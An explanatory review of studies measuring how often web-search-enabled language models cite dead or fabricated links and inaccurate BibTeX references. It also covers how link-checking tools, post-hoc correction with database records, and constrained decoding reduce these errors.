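A program can test whether a link works even without a complete list of web pages. Rao and colleagues turned their test for stale and fabricated links into a tool and gave it to three models. The models answered 435 questions using web search and could test and replace their links over several rounds. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

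The final rates count only failures the tool could confirm. It could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because websites block automated visitors. When the team opened 600 such links from an earlier test in a normal browser, 11% were dead. If the same proportion applies here, unconfirmed failures would add between one and just over two percentage points, which is more than the confirmed failures. The "before" figures also seem to come from the search tools' own records, as they did in the team's main test of these models. Part of the improvement could therefore come from comparing links a tool returned with links a model cited.

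A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same tool, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed. The model called the tool but kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 apparently fabricated links remained, some after as many as 14 rounds. Information in the prompt can therefore fail to override an answer the model is strongly inclined to produce. A program could delete every failed link without relying on the model to remove them, but this would leave some claims without a source.

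### Copying references from a database

References are harder to check than links because each has several parts that can be wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on 931 real papers. The team gave each model a paper's title and an author, and asked for the paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Missing details (10.1%) were more common than invented ones (1.8%).

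The team then added a lookup tool that retrieves a paper's record from publishers' databases. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while searching. In the other, a program retrieved the record after the model had written its entry, and the model used the record to correct it. This is the share of details that were right:

| Model | Web search only | Tool during search | Correction afterward |
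|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

When the model corrected entries after the search, 78.3% were completely correct. It also made fewer correct details wrong, 0.8% compared with 4.8% when it used the tool during the search.

The team attributes the improvement to separating the search from the correction, but the two versions also differ in how they got the paper's DOI or web address. In the first, the model had to find it before using the tool. In the second, the program took it from the test data, so it usually started with the right paper. The improvement would probably be smaller for a user who knows only a title and an author.

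The safest approach is to copy the record without having a model rewrite it. In a study by Szeider that the BibTeX paper cites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search produced perfect entries for 28.2% of 104 computer science papers. When a program exported the records directly from a database, 82.7% were perfect. In some of the remaining failures, the system chose the wrong paper, which copying cannot prevent.

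### Why false links survive in systems that search

A model with a search tool doesn't always use it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* gave the same 1,000 requests to four models. GPT-5.3 ran a search on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. When a model doesn't search, any link it gives comes from memory.

When a model searches, it can copy a link from the results or produce one from memory. To tell which had happened, the same study examined conversations that 613 people had donated from four services and looked for each cited link among the search results the model had received. It also checked the links against the Wayback Machine, much as Rao and colleagues had.

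| Service | Links cited | Found in the search results | Probably fabricated, among links in the results | Probably fabricated, among other links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 94.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude | 5,668 | 95.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 1,950 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 100% | 1.7% | none |

Almost all the links appeared in the search results, so the models seem to have copied them. Among OpenAI's models, the share was 92.7% for GPT-4o and 99.9% for GPT-5.2. Only 87 of ChatGPT's links, about one in 1,900, were absent from the results and probably fabricated. Another 845 absent links could not be checked.

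The table also gives some evidence that the archive check misclassifies real pages as fabricated, because it flagged up to 2% of the links that search tools had returned. Some of the fabrications that Rao and colleagues found in systems with web search, particularly at the 3% end of their range, may therefore have been real pages.

Missing archive copies probably can't explain the 13% rate that Rao and colleagues found for Gemini's deep research mode. They suggest that a system that works in many steps may blend parts of the addresses it has retrieved. It would then be building names from patterns in its search results as well as from patterns learned in training. The researchers could not test this because they could not see the system's search records. OpenAI's deep research agent had a much lower rate, so writing long reports does not by itself cause the problem.

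They also found that none of the dead links from four OpenAI models had archived copies, which they argue suggests that these models did not take their links from search results. A search index contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a model that copies links from it should sometimes cite one. But a model that recalls links from training should also cite some pages that have since disappeared, so this evidence doesn't distinguish copying from memory very well. Each model also had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

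The evidence that models rely on memory even after a search is stronger for references. In the BibTeX study, the models searched for 97.4% of the entries, but accuracy fell from 92.7% for famous older papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The researchers believe that a model often finds the right paper and then writes its details from memory, although the companies' systems do not show where each detail came from.

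Poor search results could explain part of this decline. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Both groups appeared after its training data ended, so memory cannot account for the difference, and the team attributes it to search engines having indexed fewer of the newest papers. Accuracy on page numbers fell the most between famous and recent papers, by 51.8 percentage points. A search result often shows a paper's title and authors but not its page numbers, so a model can find the right paper without finding its page numbers.

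For links, developers could use constrained decoding to limit the model to the addresses returned by each search, which form a short and complete list. Rao and colleagues recommend restricting models to pages they have visited. A simpler method is to have the model cite a result by number and let a program insert the address. Either method would rule out invented links, but would also exclude correct ones that the model recalls from memory. Of the ChatGPT links that did not appear in the search results, 88.8% led to working pages.
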